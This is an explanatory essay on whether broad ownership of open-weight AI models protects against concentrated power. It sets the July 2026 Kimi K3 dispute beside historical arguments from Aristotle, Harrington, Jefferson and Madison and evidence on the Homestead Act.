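# Does broad private ownership of capable AI protect against concentrated power?

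## What does it mean to own a capable AI, and why is it tied to concentrated power?

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, keep and alter. Others, including the makers of the most capable American systems, keep their models on their own servers and sell access. In 2026 a number of writers and companies defended downloadable models partly on political grounds, suggesting that people who own their AI are harder to dominate than people who rent it. People made the same argument about farmland long before computers existed.

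In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if AI comes to underpin everything else, downloadable models could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs". A yeoman owned and farmed enough land to live on without depending on a landlord or employer, while a serf worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. Applied to AI, the question is how independent people can be if they need AI to earn, learn and defend themselves but somebody else owns it. Alexander already sees a mild form of the problem in companies that let customers use a model only for the time being, under increasingly strict rules. David Siegel, of the investment firm Two Sigma, similarly complained in Fortune (2026) that closed models let a few firms decide what everyone else may build.

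Alexander calls himself neutral, doubts that downloadable AI can last, and expects criminals to use it. He also thinks people could become yeomen in other ways, though these are fewer and harder. His essay presents the choice well but does not settle whether owning a model would give anyone a yeoman's independence.

### What an AI model is

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights, billions or trillions of them, until the model predicts text well. The weights then hold most of what the model has learned, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

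Running a model means loading its weights onto chips, which then calculate a response to what the user types. Compute means the chips and chip time this takes. Training also takes compute, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes enormously more than answering a question. Someone who already has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, for example to teach it a trade's vocabulary or to stop it from refusing certain requests. Fine-tuning takes less compute than the original training.

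The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, which it can monitor and withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open-source, a distinction that James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, stressed to Scientific American. An open-weight release may include no information about the training data or the model's history, so a person can own a copy of the model without knowing what its makers trained it to do.

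### A copy, a machine or a share

"Owning AI" can mean owning a copy of a model, the hardware to run it, or a share of the companies or machines that earn income from AI. Ownership may protect people in some of these cases but not in others.

The copy is the easiest to get because the download is free, and its main advantage is permanence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's maker, Anthropic, treats that permanence as a danger in a statement the company published in July 2026, because nobody can withdraw weights after their release and monitoring their use is very difficult. Owners value the copy for the same reasons. Customers of closed models can lose access, as they did in June 2026 when the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).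 The interruption was short for Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) described by mid-July as the most advanced model widely available, but a downloaded copy would have kept working throughout.

Owning a copy of a model does not give someone the means to build a better one. Alexander writes in a footnote that people with an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve on it. He must mean improvement at the frontier, since they can still fine-tune it. Their model keeps running, but it falls further behind the models that the best-equipped laboratories build.

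An owner also needs a machine that can run the model. Some open-weight models run on a personal device and others need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The strongest ones need specialised hardware. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the 2026 dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even heavily compressed, at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary home computer. Most people who want to use K3 will have to rent the machines, even if they have the file.

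A handful of firms supply those machines. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Governments can also restrict models on rented hardware more easily than model files kept at home. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, as Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials dropped the idea, but the order would have restricted the hosting companies without affecting copies on people's own disks.

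Someone who owns a copy of a model, or a computer to run it on, has no claim on what the AI industry earns unless they also own a share in the industry. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* explains why this could matter most for income. If AI replaces labour, labour's share of GDP, now about 55%, falls and the owners of capital receive the difference. Competition among AI companies might shift profits from model developers to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, but the owners of capital would still receive them. By this argument, a household could run an excellent free model and still lose its livelihood. Shares would replace some of the lost income, but a small shareholder would have almost no say over what the models do or who may use them.

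People may be able to control an AI without owning any of it. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an online essay, separates concentration in AI development, in the hosting of AI services, and in control over what the systems do. A few firms might build and host nearly everything while millions of customers direct the work, much as people who rent Amazon's servers choose the software that runs on them. A commenter objected that developers and hosts could cut everyone off at the critical moment. The essay's author replied that hosts depend on their customers' money, and that contracts and laws could bind them as they bind banks. The June withdrawal somewhat supports the commenter, because a government cut off access and Anthropic's need for paying customers did not prevent it.

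### What counts as concentrated power

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide for everyone else and nobody can effectively resist or remove them. A rich company that still faces rivals, courts and voters does not fit that definition, however much influence it has. Stead and Hobbs define an extreme form, starting from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance. In their definition, AI enables a small group to gain power, the group severely disempowers a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

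The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours considers power extremely concentrated when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

Power could become concentrated in a company, a government, or one person or small group, and a safeguard against one of these might do little about the others. A company would gain power through wealth. If it automated AI research before its rivals did, it might hold a temporary monopoly and grow faster than the economies around it, until governments could no longer enforce decisions it disliked. A government already controls the army, the police and the tax office. AI could let it run all three with fewer people who could refuse an order, and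 if AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, its leaders would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered.

A single person or small group could capture a government or company from within. Presidents have always needed generals and officials, and chief executives have needed boards and senior staff. Stead and Hobbs think that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace these people, who are also best placed to revolt. But 80,000 Hours cautions that someone who seized one institution, even the world's most powerful government, would still be far from deciding everything. Remedies can also conflict, since closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

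Ownership matters because ordinary people's power has rested largely on other people needing them. Employers need workers, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers. 80,000 Hours argues that if all economic and military activity were automated, people would have no valuable labour to withhold and no compelling force to exert, so strikes and uprisings would lose their effect. Property is the obvious candidate to replace labour as people's hold over the powerful, and AI would be the property that counted. The comparison with yeomen relies on this step, which is shaky because it assumes that people can use their property effectively against a much stronger opponent, when the owner of one copy of a model might face an opponent who runs millions.

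### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became a public dispute because of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled it in mid-July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5, Scientific American reported. Within three days, heavy demand left the company short of computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscribers.

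On 20 July Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were again considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The options ranged from public warnings and procurement rules to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Two days later the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on another model's outputs. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions, according to Caixin Global (2026). Moonshot denied the charge. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed anything.

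The industry replied on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Its signatories argue that open weights free customers from dependence on a single provider, and that the resulting competition spreads the gains from AI beyond a few hands (Microsoft, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). They call a small number of closed models "single points of failure". They also concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July, 132 by 28 July according to Caixin Global, and more than 270 by 3 August.

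Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Amodei wrote that his company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disputed their view that wide access necessarily favours defenders over attackers. He asked for chip controls, limits on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing.

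No general ban followed. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder summarises. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House's August framework for cooperating with developers before a model's release includes a line stating that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out. By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, though *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps such as procurement bans.

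### Who gains from open models

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, and cloud companies rent machines to customers who want to run models too large for their own. Businesses such as Replit, which builds its services on other firms' models, get lower prices and more control. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, and cheap open models could reduce their profit margins, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The first list of signatories fits this division, since none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories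 of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal.

Google and OpenAI both signed within days, though they sell mostly closed models. Google also has a large cloud business. Forlini suggests OpenAI may have worried that federal officials would dictate which models companies can offer. Moonshot had its own commercial motive for giving K3 away. American export controls have kept advanced chips scarce in China, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights lets other companies distribute the model on their own hardware.

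Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together control most of the world's AI compute, signed the letter, as did Nvidia. These companies defended the free circulation of copies. The signatories asked policymakers to widen access to compute for startups and researchers, but proposed nothing that would spread ownership of the machines or the profits.

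## Why did earlier thinkers expect small landowners to keep rulers in check?

The belief that widespread property ownership restrains rulers is much older than the American yeoman farmer. Aristotle held a version of it in the fourth century BC, James Harrington turned it into a rule about land in the 1650s, and Thomas Jefferson's generation tried to write it into law. These thinkers disagreed about what owners could do to restrain a ruler, and some noticed weaknesses in the idea that later admirers of the yeoman forgot.

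### Aristotle's middle class

In the *Politics*, Aristotle divides the people of any city into the very rich, the very poor and those in between. He thinks the very rich never learn to obey and so can only rule as despots, while the very poor are too downtrodden to command, so the two together make a city of masters and slaves. People with moderate property can both give and take orders, and if there are enough of them, they can side against whichever extreme is trying to dominate. They also serve as arbiter, because rich and poor distrust each other too much to take turns in office. Aristotle admits that constitutions based on this middle group had hardly ever existed.

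He also describes how tyrants deal with subjects who have some property. Dionysius of Syracuse taxed his people so heavily that within five years all their property had gone to the treasury. Other rulers made their subjects work on huge building projects, such as the pyramids, which kept them poor and too busy to plot. People do not overthrow a tyrant until they begin to trust one another, so tyrants also ban clubs, send out spies and turn friends against each other, and owning a farm does little to protect people from these methods.

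Aristotle thought farmers were the best population for a democracy, but for a reason Jefferson would have disliked. They have no leisure, rarely attend the assembly, and would rather work than hold office. As evidence, he notes that they patiently endured the old tyrannies, and still endured oligarchies in his own day, as long as the rulers let them work and left their property alone.

### Harrington and the balance of land

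James Harrington attended Charles I during the king's captivity. After the king's execution in 1649, Harrington tried to work out why the monarchy had collapsed, and he decided that the cause was a change in who owned the country's land. He set out this theory in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), which describes an imaginary state that is plainly England.

Harrington's rule is that the form of government follows the ownership of land. If one man holds about three quarters of it, as Harrington believed the Ottoman sultan did, the state is an absolute monarchy. If a nobility holds that much, it is a mixed monarchy, as England had been. If the people hold it, divided so that no small group outweighs them, it is a commonwealth. Force can sustain a government that does not match the ownership of its land, but never for long. An even split between nobles and people is worse, because one side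 has to destroy the other.

Harrington argued that a man who lacks bread becomes the servant of whoever feeds him, so someone who feeds a whole people rules them. Thomas Hobbes had traced all government to armed force. Harrington replied that force requires an army, which he called a beast with "a great belly", and that an army obeys whoever owns the land that feeds it. He thought money mattered much less because, unlike land, it isn't fixed in place and can easily disappear, though he made an exception for places that live by trade, such as Genoa and Holland.

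To stop the balance from shifting again, Oceana has an agrarian law that permanently limits estates. Nobody may buy or accept land that would take his holdings above £2,000 a year in revenue. A man who already has more may keep it, but if he has several sons he must divide it among them. The law also caps dowries at £1,500, so that families cannot rebuild great estates through marriage. Harrington calculates that the country's land makes 5,000 lots of £2,000 each, and concludes that there can never be fewer than 5,000 owners. This is slightly wrong, since an only son could inherit an estate of any size. He argues that 5,000 owners would not scrap the limit, because that would mean agreeing to rob one another, and would not bring in a king, because they would have to pay for him.

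Harrington's law would allow as few as five thousand people to own all the land in a country of around five million. He thought ownership would never become that concentrated, but his law only limits how much one person can own and gives nothing to a labourer with no land.

Harrington has a character, Lord Philautus, heir to £10,000 a year, argue the other side. Philautus objects that Venice manages without a law limiting wealth, that such limits discourage work, and that ancient Israel divided its land equally and asked for a king anyway. The lawgiver replies to this last point that a people with equal land can lose its liberty only by giving it away. So even in theory, wide ownership protects people from a ruler who imposes himself but does not stop them from choosing one.

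### Jefferson's fifty acres

According to the Online Library of Liberty's page on *Oceana*, Thomas Hollis circulated reprints of the book in the American colonies, where it found readers. In May 1776 John Adams wrote to James Sullivan, a fellow Massachusetts politician, that Harrington's maxim that power follows property was as infallible in politics as the equality of action and reaction is in mechanics. He concluded that the way to keep power with the multitude was to make it easy for everyone to acquire small amounts of land.

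Jefferson's *Draft Constitution for Virginia* of 13 June 1776 would have given every adult who had never owned fifty acres enough public land to reach that amount. Nobody else could receive public land. A man could vote if he owned twenty-five acres in the countryside or paid taxes, so a full grant would have provided twice the land needed to vote. The draft set no limit on large estates, but it would have broken up many by dividing inheritances equally among sons and daughters. Virginia's convention adopted a different constitution that month, and the land grant never became law.

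Jefferson explained the thinking a few years later. In Query XIX of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he argued that Americans should mostly leave manufacturing to Europe, where countries needed workshops because all their land was taken. America had plenty of land. He thought a farmer lived off his own soil and effort, while a craftsman depended on the "caprice of customers". Such dependence, he wrote, makes people servile and easy to bribe, and so "prepares fit tools for the designs of ambition".

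Jefferson thought that relying on customers made a person dependent, which would apply even to a self-employed carpenter. Yet he did not want farmers to be self-sufficient. He expected them to sell their crops abroad and buy European cloth, and they had woven coarse cloth at home during the war only because they had to. Independence here seems to mean having something to fall back on, since a farmer who fell out with his cloth merchant could still eat and could make do with worse clothes for a while.

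In October 1785 Jefferson wrote to Madison that small landholders were "the most precious part of a state". He added that property law has gone too far where land lies idle and poor people have no work. Madison agreed in his reply that the poor would be less miserable wherever government was freer and the laws favoured dividing property.

In *An Examination into the Leading Principles of the Federal Constitution* (1787), Noah Webster, later famous for his dictionary, ranked the wide distribution of land above trial by jury, freedom of the press and Magna Carta as a safeguard of freedom. He argued that people with property will have power and will use it to defend their other rights, so Americans had no reason to worry about press freedom. Eleven years later, when farm ownership was still common among free white men, Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false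 and malicious attacks on the government. Prosecutors used it against newspaper editors. Webster was therefore wrong that such rights could not be abridged, though voters turned the government out in 1800 and the act lapsed the next year.

### Liberty as having no master

These writers understood liberty mainly as what the philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), calls freedom as non-domination, rather than as being left alone. One person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices at will, with nothing forcing him to consider the other's interests, even if he never interferes. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order he dislikes, but he is still unfree because his comfort depends on the master's mood. A law, however, can interfere with people without dominating them if they control how it is made.

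Hobbes remarked that a citizen of Lucca, an Italian republic with the word LIBERTAS on its towers, had no more freedom from the laws than a subject in Constantinople. Harrington replied that even the grandest pasha held his estate and his life at the sultan's will, while the poorest landowner in Lucca held both under laws he helped make.

On this view, a generous landlord does not solve the problem, because his tenant still has to stay in his favor. The same complaint applies to rented AI, even with good service and low prices, if the provider can change the terms whenever it likes. But a title to land protects its owner only if courts uphold it. Pettit therefore relies mainly on law and on citizens' power to contest decisions, and treats economic independence as a support for them.

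### Independence and withholding

Earlier writers made four different claims about how property checks power. Owners can live without a patron's favour (independence), refuse to supply what rulers need (withholding), resist physically (force), or act effectively in politics (voice). These writers blurred the claims, but each rests on its own premises and can be false while the others are true.

Jefferson's main theme is independence. His argument depends on the assumptions that property provides a living, that nobody can easily take it away, and that people who need no favours will act independently. Debt undermines the first two. Virginia's tobacco planters, including Jefferson, were heavily in debt to British merchants however much land they had. Greek lawgivers saw this danger early, and Aristotle mentions a law that forbade borrowing against a certain part of each man's land. Taxes can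 do the same damage, as they did at Syracuse. The third assumption is even weaker if Aristotle's patient farmers are typical, because a clever tyrant only has to leave them alone. Aristotle reports that the longest tyranny in Greece lasted a hundred years because its rulers treated their subjects with moderation.

Harrington argued that an army must be fed, so if the people own the source of food and money, a ruler has to ask them for it and they can refuse. Madison describes a milder form of withholding in *The Federalist 46*, an essay of January 1788 supporting ratification of the American constitution. Citizens could refuse to co-operate with federal officers over an unpopular measure, and state governments could put legal obstacles in the way.

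This check works only if the ruler depends on the landowners for money. A king with a silver mine or a foreign subsidy can pay soldiers without consulting his subjects, and the soldiers can then seize the harvest. Those meant to check a ruler can also come to depend on the ruler's money. Southern state governments in the twentieth century refused to co-operate with school desegregation, much as Madison had imagined, but they had come to need federal funds. A commentary titled *Federalist No. 46*, on the website of the legal scholar David Kopel, says that their formal resistance ended after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education money to segregated schools.

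Harrington's "balance" measures shares of a fixed stock of land, so any acre a farmer owns is one the lord does not. He therefore had no reason to spell out the further condition that what the people own, the ruler must lack. AI models don't meet that condition, because ten million people can each own a copy without reducing what the company or government running the same model has.

### Madison's arithmetic

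Madison's essay is the classic statement of the argument from force. He supposes that the federal government somehow builds the largest army the country can support, and that the army is wholly loyal to it. By the best estimates, he says, no country can keep more than a hundredth of its people, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms, in a standing army. For the United States that meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. They would face a militia of nearly half a million, led by officers chosen from among themselves, and be outnumbered by between 17 and 20 to one.

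Madison's figures imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million, of whom 625,000 to 750,000 could fight, so he was counting on at least two thirds of them to turn out. His population figure was too low, since the 1790 census found about 3.9 million people, some 700,000 of them enslaved. An army of one in a hundred would have had 39,000 men, and his militia of half a million would still have outnumbered it by nearly 13 to one. His conclusion therefore holds even if his figures are quite far off. It depends much more on what he assumed about the two sides.

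Madison treats a militiaman as roughly the equal of a soldier and cites the war against Britain as proof. But George Washington, who commanded in that war, told Congress in 1776 that depending on militia was like resting on a broken staff, and the decisive victory at Yorktown needed a French army and fleet. The gap between militiamen and soldiers has widened since. America's active-duty forces, about 1.3 million people in a country of some 340 million, are still well under Madison's maximum of one in a hundred, but a citizen's rifle no longer compares with their weapons. Aristotle noticed that weapons shape constitutions. He writes that the governing class came from the knights while cavalry decided battles, and that more people gained a share in government as heavy infantry grew in strength.

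Madison also assumed that the public would never tolerate a government building up a permanent army. According to the commentary on Kopel's site, he was right for about a century and a half, after which the country kept a large military. He also pictured a few traitors in office facing a united people, but would-be dictators usually have armed supporters of their own.

The organisation behind the militia matters most. In Federalist No. 46, Madison says that if the peoples of Europe had only weapons, it is "not certain" that they would fail to throw off their kings. He is confident they would succeed if they also had local governments that could "collect the national will, and direct the national force", and officers loyal to those governments. The essay does not discuss land. Jefferson's 1776 drafts of a Virginia constitution connect land and arms. In the second and third drafts, he bracketed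 a phrase that would have guaranteed a freeman the use of arms only "within his own lands or tenements". The drafts would also have banned standing armies in peacetime.

### Voice

Adams's letter is mostly about political voice. He thought men without property have no judgment of their own and vote as some richer man directs. He concluded that land should be easy to get and that Massachusetts should keep its property test for voters. The same premise can justify giving people property or denying them the vote. Sullivan had written that anyone bound to obey the laws has a right to consent to them, because laws punish the poor as well as the rich. He thought it absurd that a man worth forty shillings a year could vote when a man worth thirty-nine could not.

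Harrington did not think broad land ownership was enough to produce good politics. In Oceana, he combined the agrarian law with an elaborate ballot copied from Venice and a rule that members of the assemblies serve three years and then sit out three. Owners also need to know what their rulers are doing, which is why Webster lists public education as a support for freedom. They also need spare time, which Aristotle's farmers did not have.

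People may not need property to have a political voice. Adams wrote when landlords could see how their tenants voted. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, and American states followed from the 1880s. Tenants could then vote against their landlords in reasonable safety without owning land, so the secret ballot provided some of the independence that these writers had expected from landownership.

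### From land to capital

By 1900 most people in Britain lived in towns and worked for wages, and fifty acres each was no longer a serious proposal. Hilaire Belloc, an Anglo-French writer and former member of parliament, argued in *The Servile State* (1912) that a society in which everyone is legally free but only a few own the means of production cannot last. Because the propertyless want security and the owners want a dependable workforce, he expected them to settle on laws that guaranteed the poor a living and obliged them to work for it. People would give up their independence this way without anyone seizing power, and the arrangement would seem reasonable at the time. Belloc thought Britain's new national insurance scheme was a step toward it. He and G. K. Chesterton, who made the case in *The Outline of Sanity* (1926), wanted property spread among so many families that owning it was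 normal. They called this distributism, and they applied it to shops and workshops as well as farms.

The economist James Meade applied the argument fully to modern capital in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He worried that if machines did most of the work, wages would fall, a few owners would take most of the income, and many other people would end up as their servants. He called this a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". One of his remedies was a property-owning democracy, in which the state would use inheritance taxes and other measures to spread private wealth widely. For instance, taxing heirs according to how much they have already received gives rich people a reason to leave their money to people who have little.

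John Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from Meade and made it central to his theory of justice. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) he contrasts such a system with the capitalist welfare state, which lets a small class control most productive assets and then tops up the incomes of the poor. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and education at the start, so that a few people cannot run the economy and, through it, politics. Rawls is mainly concerned with political voice, because equal votes give people little influence when their opponents can use their wealth to dominate campaigns.

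Much of the argument for land does not apply to capital in general. Dividends can free a person from an employer if they are large enough, and they may pay for some political activity. But shares do not feed their owner as land can, and their value depends on managers and courts. They give their owner little to withhold from a government and nothing to fight with. Harrington's worry about money being "upon the wing" applies fully to shares, and to current proposals for universal basic capital, which would give every citizen income-earning assets.

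### Whose independence?

Jefferson championed small farmers but was a large landowner himself. He inherited two thirds of his father's 7,500 acres at fourteen, and by 1776 he owned more than 10,000 acres and enslaved about 180 people, according to Stanley Katz (1976), in *Thomas Jefferson and the Right to Property*. In Query XVIII of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, just before his praise of farmers, Jefferson describes slavery as a daily training in tyranny that turns masters into despots, and says that very few slave owners ever do any work.

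*Based Neo-Jeffersonianism* (TU: Thoughts at Work, 2026), an essay for the 250th anniversary of American independence, answers the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that critics condemn Jefferson by a standard he set himself, and that people who use phones made from Congolese cobalt are in no position to gloat. It does not address the more damaging objection that some Virginians owed their independence to the dependence of others. Political life takes time that working farmers lack, and slave owners had that time because enslaved people worked for them. Small farms in New England ran mainly on family labour, so yeoman farming did not require slavery. But wide ownership did not protect the people it left out, because a majority with land, guns and votes could resist a distant government while holding a minority in bondage.

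The reliance on family labour raises the question of women's position. Under English and American common law a married woman's property mostly came under her husband's control, so only the husband in an independent household was independent. Adams told Sullivan that men without property were as dependent on whoever fed and employed them as wives were on their husbands, so anyone who wanted to let those men vote must admit women too. He expected Sullivan to find this ridiculous, but the same reasoning is a good argument for letting women own property. Jefferson's proposal that daughters inherit equally would have moved a little in that direction, although his draft still gave the landowner's vote only to men.

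Jefferson's 1776 draft forbids granting any land until the public has bought it from its native owners, with a special act of the assembly for each purchase. Whatever he intended, giving every adult fifty acres required a continual supply of new land, and the easiest way to satisfy citizens was at the expense of people who were not citizens. Harrington's method of dividing existing estates avoids this problem but makes enemies at home, as Lord Philautus demonstrates. Copying a model file takes nothing from anyone else, so the objection about taking land from others does not apply to AI, but for the same reason a copy gives its owner little to withhold.

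Owners may still not act together, a difficulty Aristotle's tyrants understood. Each has something to lose and would rather someone else took the risk. In 1852 Karl Marx compared the French peasants who had helped elect Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, many of whom owned their land, to potatoes in a sack, all alike and unconnected. When Bonaparte overthrew the republic in 1851, tens of thousands of people in the provinces took up arms, but the army dispersed them within days, and a large majority of voters approved the coup. It is uncertain whether owners of AI would combine any better. Harrington thought a shared interest in keeping their land would be enough to unite 5,000 proprietors. Madison relied instead on thirteen state governments that already had assemblies, militia officers and the loyalty of their people.

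## Did giving away land in the United States spread power?

In 1776 Jefferson proposed that Virginia give fifty acres to its landless adults. Virginia never did, but Congress adopted a much larger scheme in the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave about 270 million acres, a tenth of the country's land, to some 1.6 million people. The Act still has admirers, and *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, borrows its name for a proposed "AI Homestead".

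The Homestead Act could spread power only if small farmers got the land, kept it, and gained some influence through it. There is some doubt about each step. The Dawes Act of 1887 later promised individual farms to Native Americans, who lost most of their land within fifty years.

### How the Homestead Act worked

According to the National Archives' *Homestead Act (1862)*, any adult citizen who had never fought against the United States could claim up to 160 acres of surveyed public land, as could immigrants who had declared that they intended to become citizens. Claimants had to live on the land and farm it for five years, then have two witnesses confirm that they had. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* (Mattheis and Raz, 2021) puts the total fees at $18. Settlers with money could skip most of the wait by paying $1.25 an acre after six months.

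The Homestead Act protected small holdings by granting each settler no more than 160 acres and by barring creditors from seizing the land for debts the settler had run up before receiving title. Once settlers had title, they could sell or mortgage the land to anyone. Unlike Harrington's proposed agrarian law, the Act did not limit how much land a buyer could accumulate.

Southern politicians opposed giving away western land for years, because a West of small farms would leave no room for slavery to expand. Congress passed a homestead bill in 1860, but President Buchanan vetoed it. A homestead bill became law only after the South had seceded and its members had left Congress. Slaveholders evidently believed that ownership of the West would affect who ran the country. But the giveaway came after power had already shifted, so it can't have been the whole cause of any political differences that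 followed.

### Who got the land

Land was a small part of the cost of starting a farm. A settler also had to pay for the journey, tools, seed, animals and a house, and feed a family until the first decent harvest. Mattheis and Raz cite estimates of $600 to $1,600 for all this, when a labourer earned about $1.11 a day. The Homestead Act saved a settler $182 compared with buying the same plot from the government. That was more than half a year's wages, but a labourer without savings still could not afford to start. Most claimants came from nearby. Iowans moved to Nebraska, for example, and Minnesotans to South Dakota.

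According to the National Archives, the government disposed of about 500 million acres between 1862 and 1904, of which only 80 million went to homesteaders. Most of the rest went to speculators, cattle owners, miners, loggers and railways. Homesteaders received 270 million acres in all, so they must have received about 190 million of them after 1904. Much of that was dry or otherwise poor land for which Congress had raised the 160-acre limit. *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) cites research by Jeremy Atack showing that landlessness among farm workers in the Midwest was about as common in 1880 as in 1860, before the Homestead Act.

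The homestead rules were liberal for their time. Immigrants and single women could claim land, as the National Park Service's *The Homestead Act* notes. Wives generally could not, because officials treated the husband as head of the family. Asian immigrants could not either, because the law barred them from becoming citizens. Most Native Americans, whose former land was being given away, were not citizens.

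Freed slaves needed land most and got very little. In January 1865 General William Sherman reserved coastal land in South Carolina, Georgia and Florida for freed families, in plots of up to forty acres, but President Andrew Johnson soon returned most of it to its former owners. Congress passed the Southern Homestead Act of 1866, which opened about 46 million acres of public land in Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi. The act excluded people who had supported the Confederacy until the end of that year, to give freed people and loyal whites a head start.

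The head start did little to help freed people. Many had signed labour contracts that ran until the end of the year, few had money for tools, and much of the land was swamp or pine forest that planters had never wanted. By 1869 only about 4,000 Black families had applied, from a freed population of about four million. Congress repealed the act in 1876, and timber companies then bought large tracts. The government left the planters' own estates mostly intact, so it never tested whether dividing a ruling class's land weakens its rule.

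### Land and local government

Schools are a good place to look for signs that large landowners dominate politics. In 1930, local governments raised about 83% of the money for American public schools, largely from property taxes. Large landowners paid much of this tax and could hire labourers who had little schooling, so they had less reason to support school spending.

In *Inequality and Redistribution*, the economist Rodney Ramcharan compared school spending in 2,966 counties with different levels of inequality in farm size. He measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all farms are the same size and approaches one as a few farms take nearly all the land. In the early version (Ramcharan, 2006), school spending per person was about 18% lower where inequality was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between counties. The gap was about 13%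 in counties that were more urban than three quarters of the rest. The published version (Ramcharan, 2010) also found that the relationship was strongest in very rural counties, where the large landowners also controlled most of the economy. We would expect this pattern if land brought power, since a landowner has less influence in a place with factories and merchants.

Poor schools might themselves make a county more unequal, so to get the 18% figure Ramcharan used only the part of land inequality that he could predict from erratic rainfall, temperature and terrain. The reasoning is that bad years drive out small farmers and leave the land to larger ones. The simple correlation is only about a third as large. The method assumes that weather and terrain affect school budgets only through land inequality, but erratic weather might also, for example, make people want more help from government.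 The result holds when Ramcharan predicts inequality from the crops that counties grew instead, though the estimate shrinks.

*Wealth Distribution and the Provision of Public Goods*, a study of counties in 1890, estimates that a county with one standard deviation more inequality in farm sizes would have had a property tax rate of 1.1% instead of 1.3%. Poverty reduces the revenue from a given rate, so the lower rate suggests that unequal counties spent less by political choice, not just because they were poor. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2009), in *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions*, argue that concentrated landownership delayed public schooling more broadly. An earlier draft by Galor and colleagues supports this by comparing states as high schools spread in the early twentieth century. Raghuram Rajan and Ramcharan reported in 2011 that counties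 with concentrated landownership also had fewer banks per person and more expensive credit. They suspected that landowners preferred neighbours who could not borrow elsewhere.

Large landowners could protect their position through voting rules. Texas made even poor men pay a poll tax to vote, and part of the tax funded schools. The state also capped the property tax for schools at 35 cents per $100 of value. Across states, Ramcharan found closer elections where farms were more equal in size, but he calls this evidence tentative, and it rests on far fewer observations than the county results.

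These studies share a weakness in how they measure ownership. The census counted each tenant's plot as a separate farm. A plantation with forty sharecroppers, who farmed it in return for part of the crop, could therefore appear as forty small farms. The error was probably greatest in the South, where landlords had the most control over the people who worked for them.

Regions also differed in much more than land. Counties on the Pacific coast had about the same typical land inequality as southern ones, yet in 1930 they spent $27.11 per person on schools, compared with $7.79 in the South. Southern states had disenfranchised nearly all Black voters and many poor whites, and they ran separate, badly funded schools for Black children. Comparing Nebraska with Mississippi would therefore attribute to the Homestead Act differences that existed long before any settler filed a claim. Ramcharan instead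 compares counties within the same state, which removes statewide differences in law but does not show what the Act did.

### The railway checkerboard

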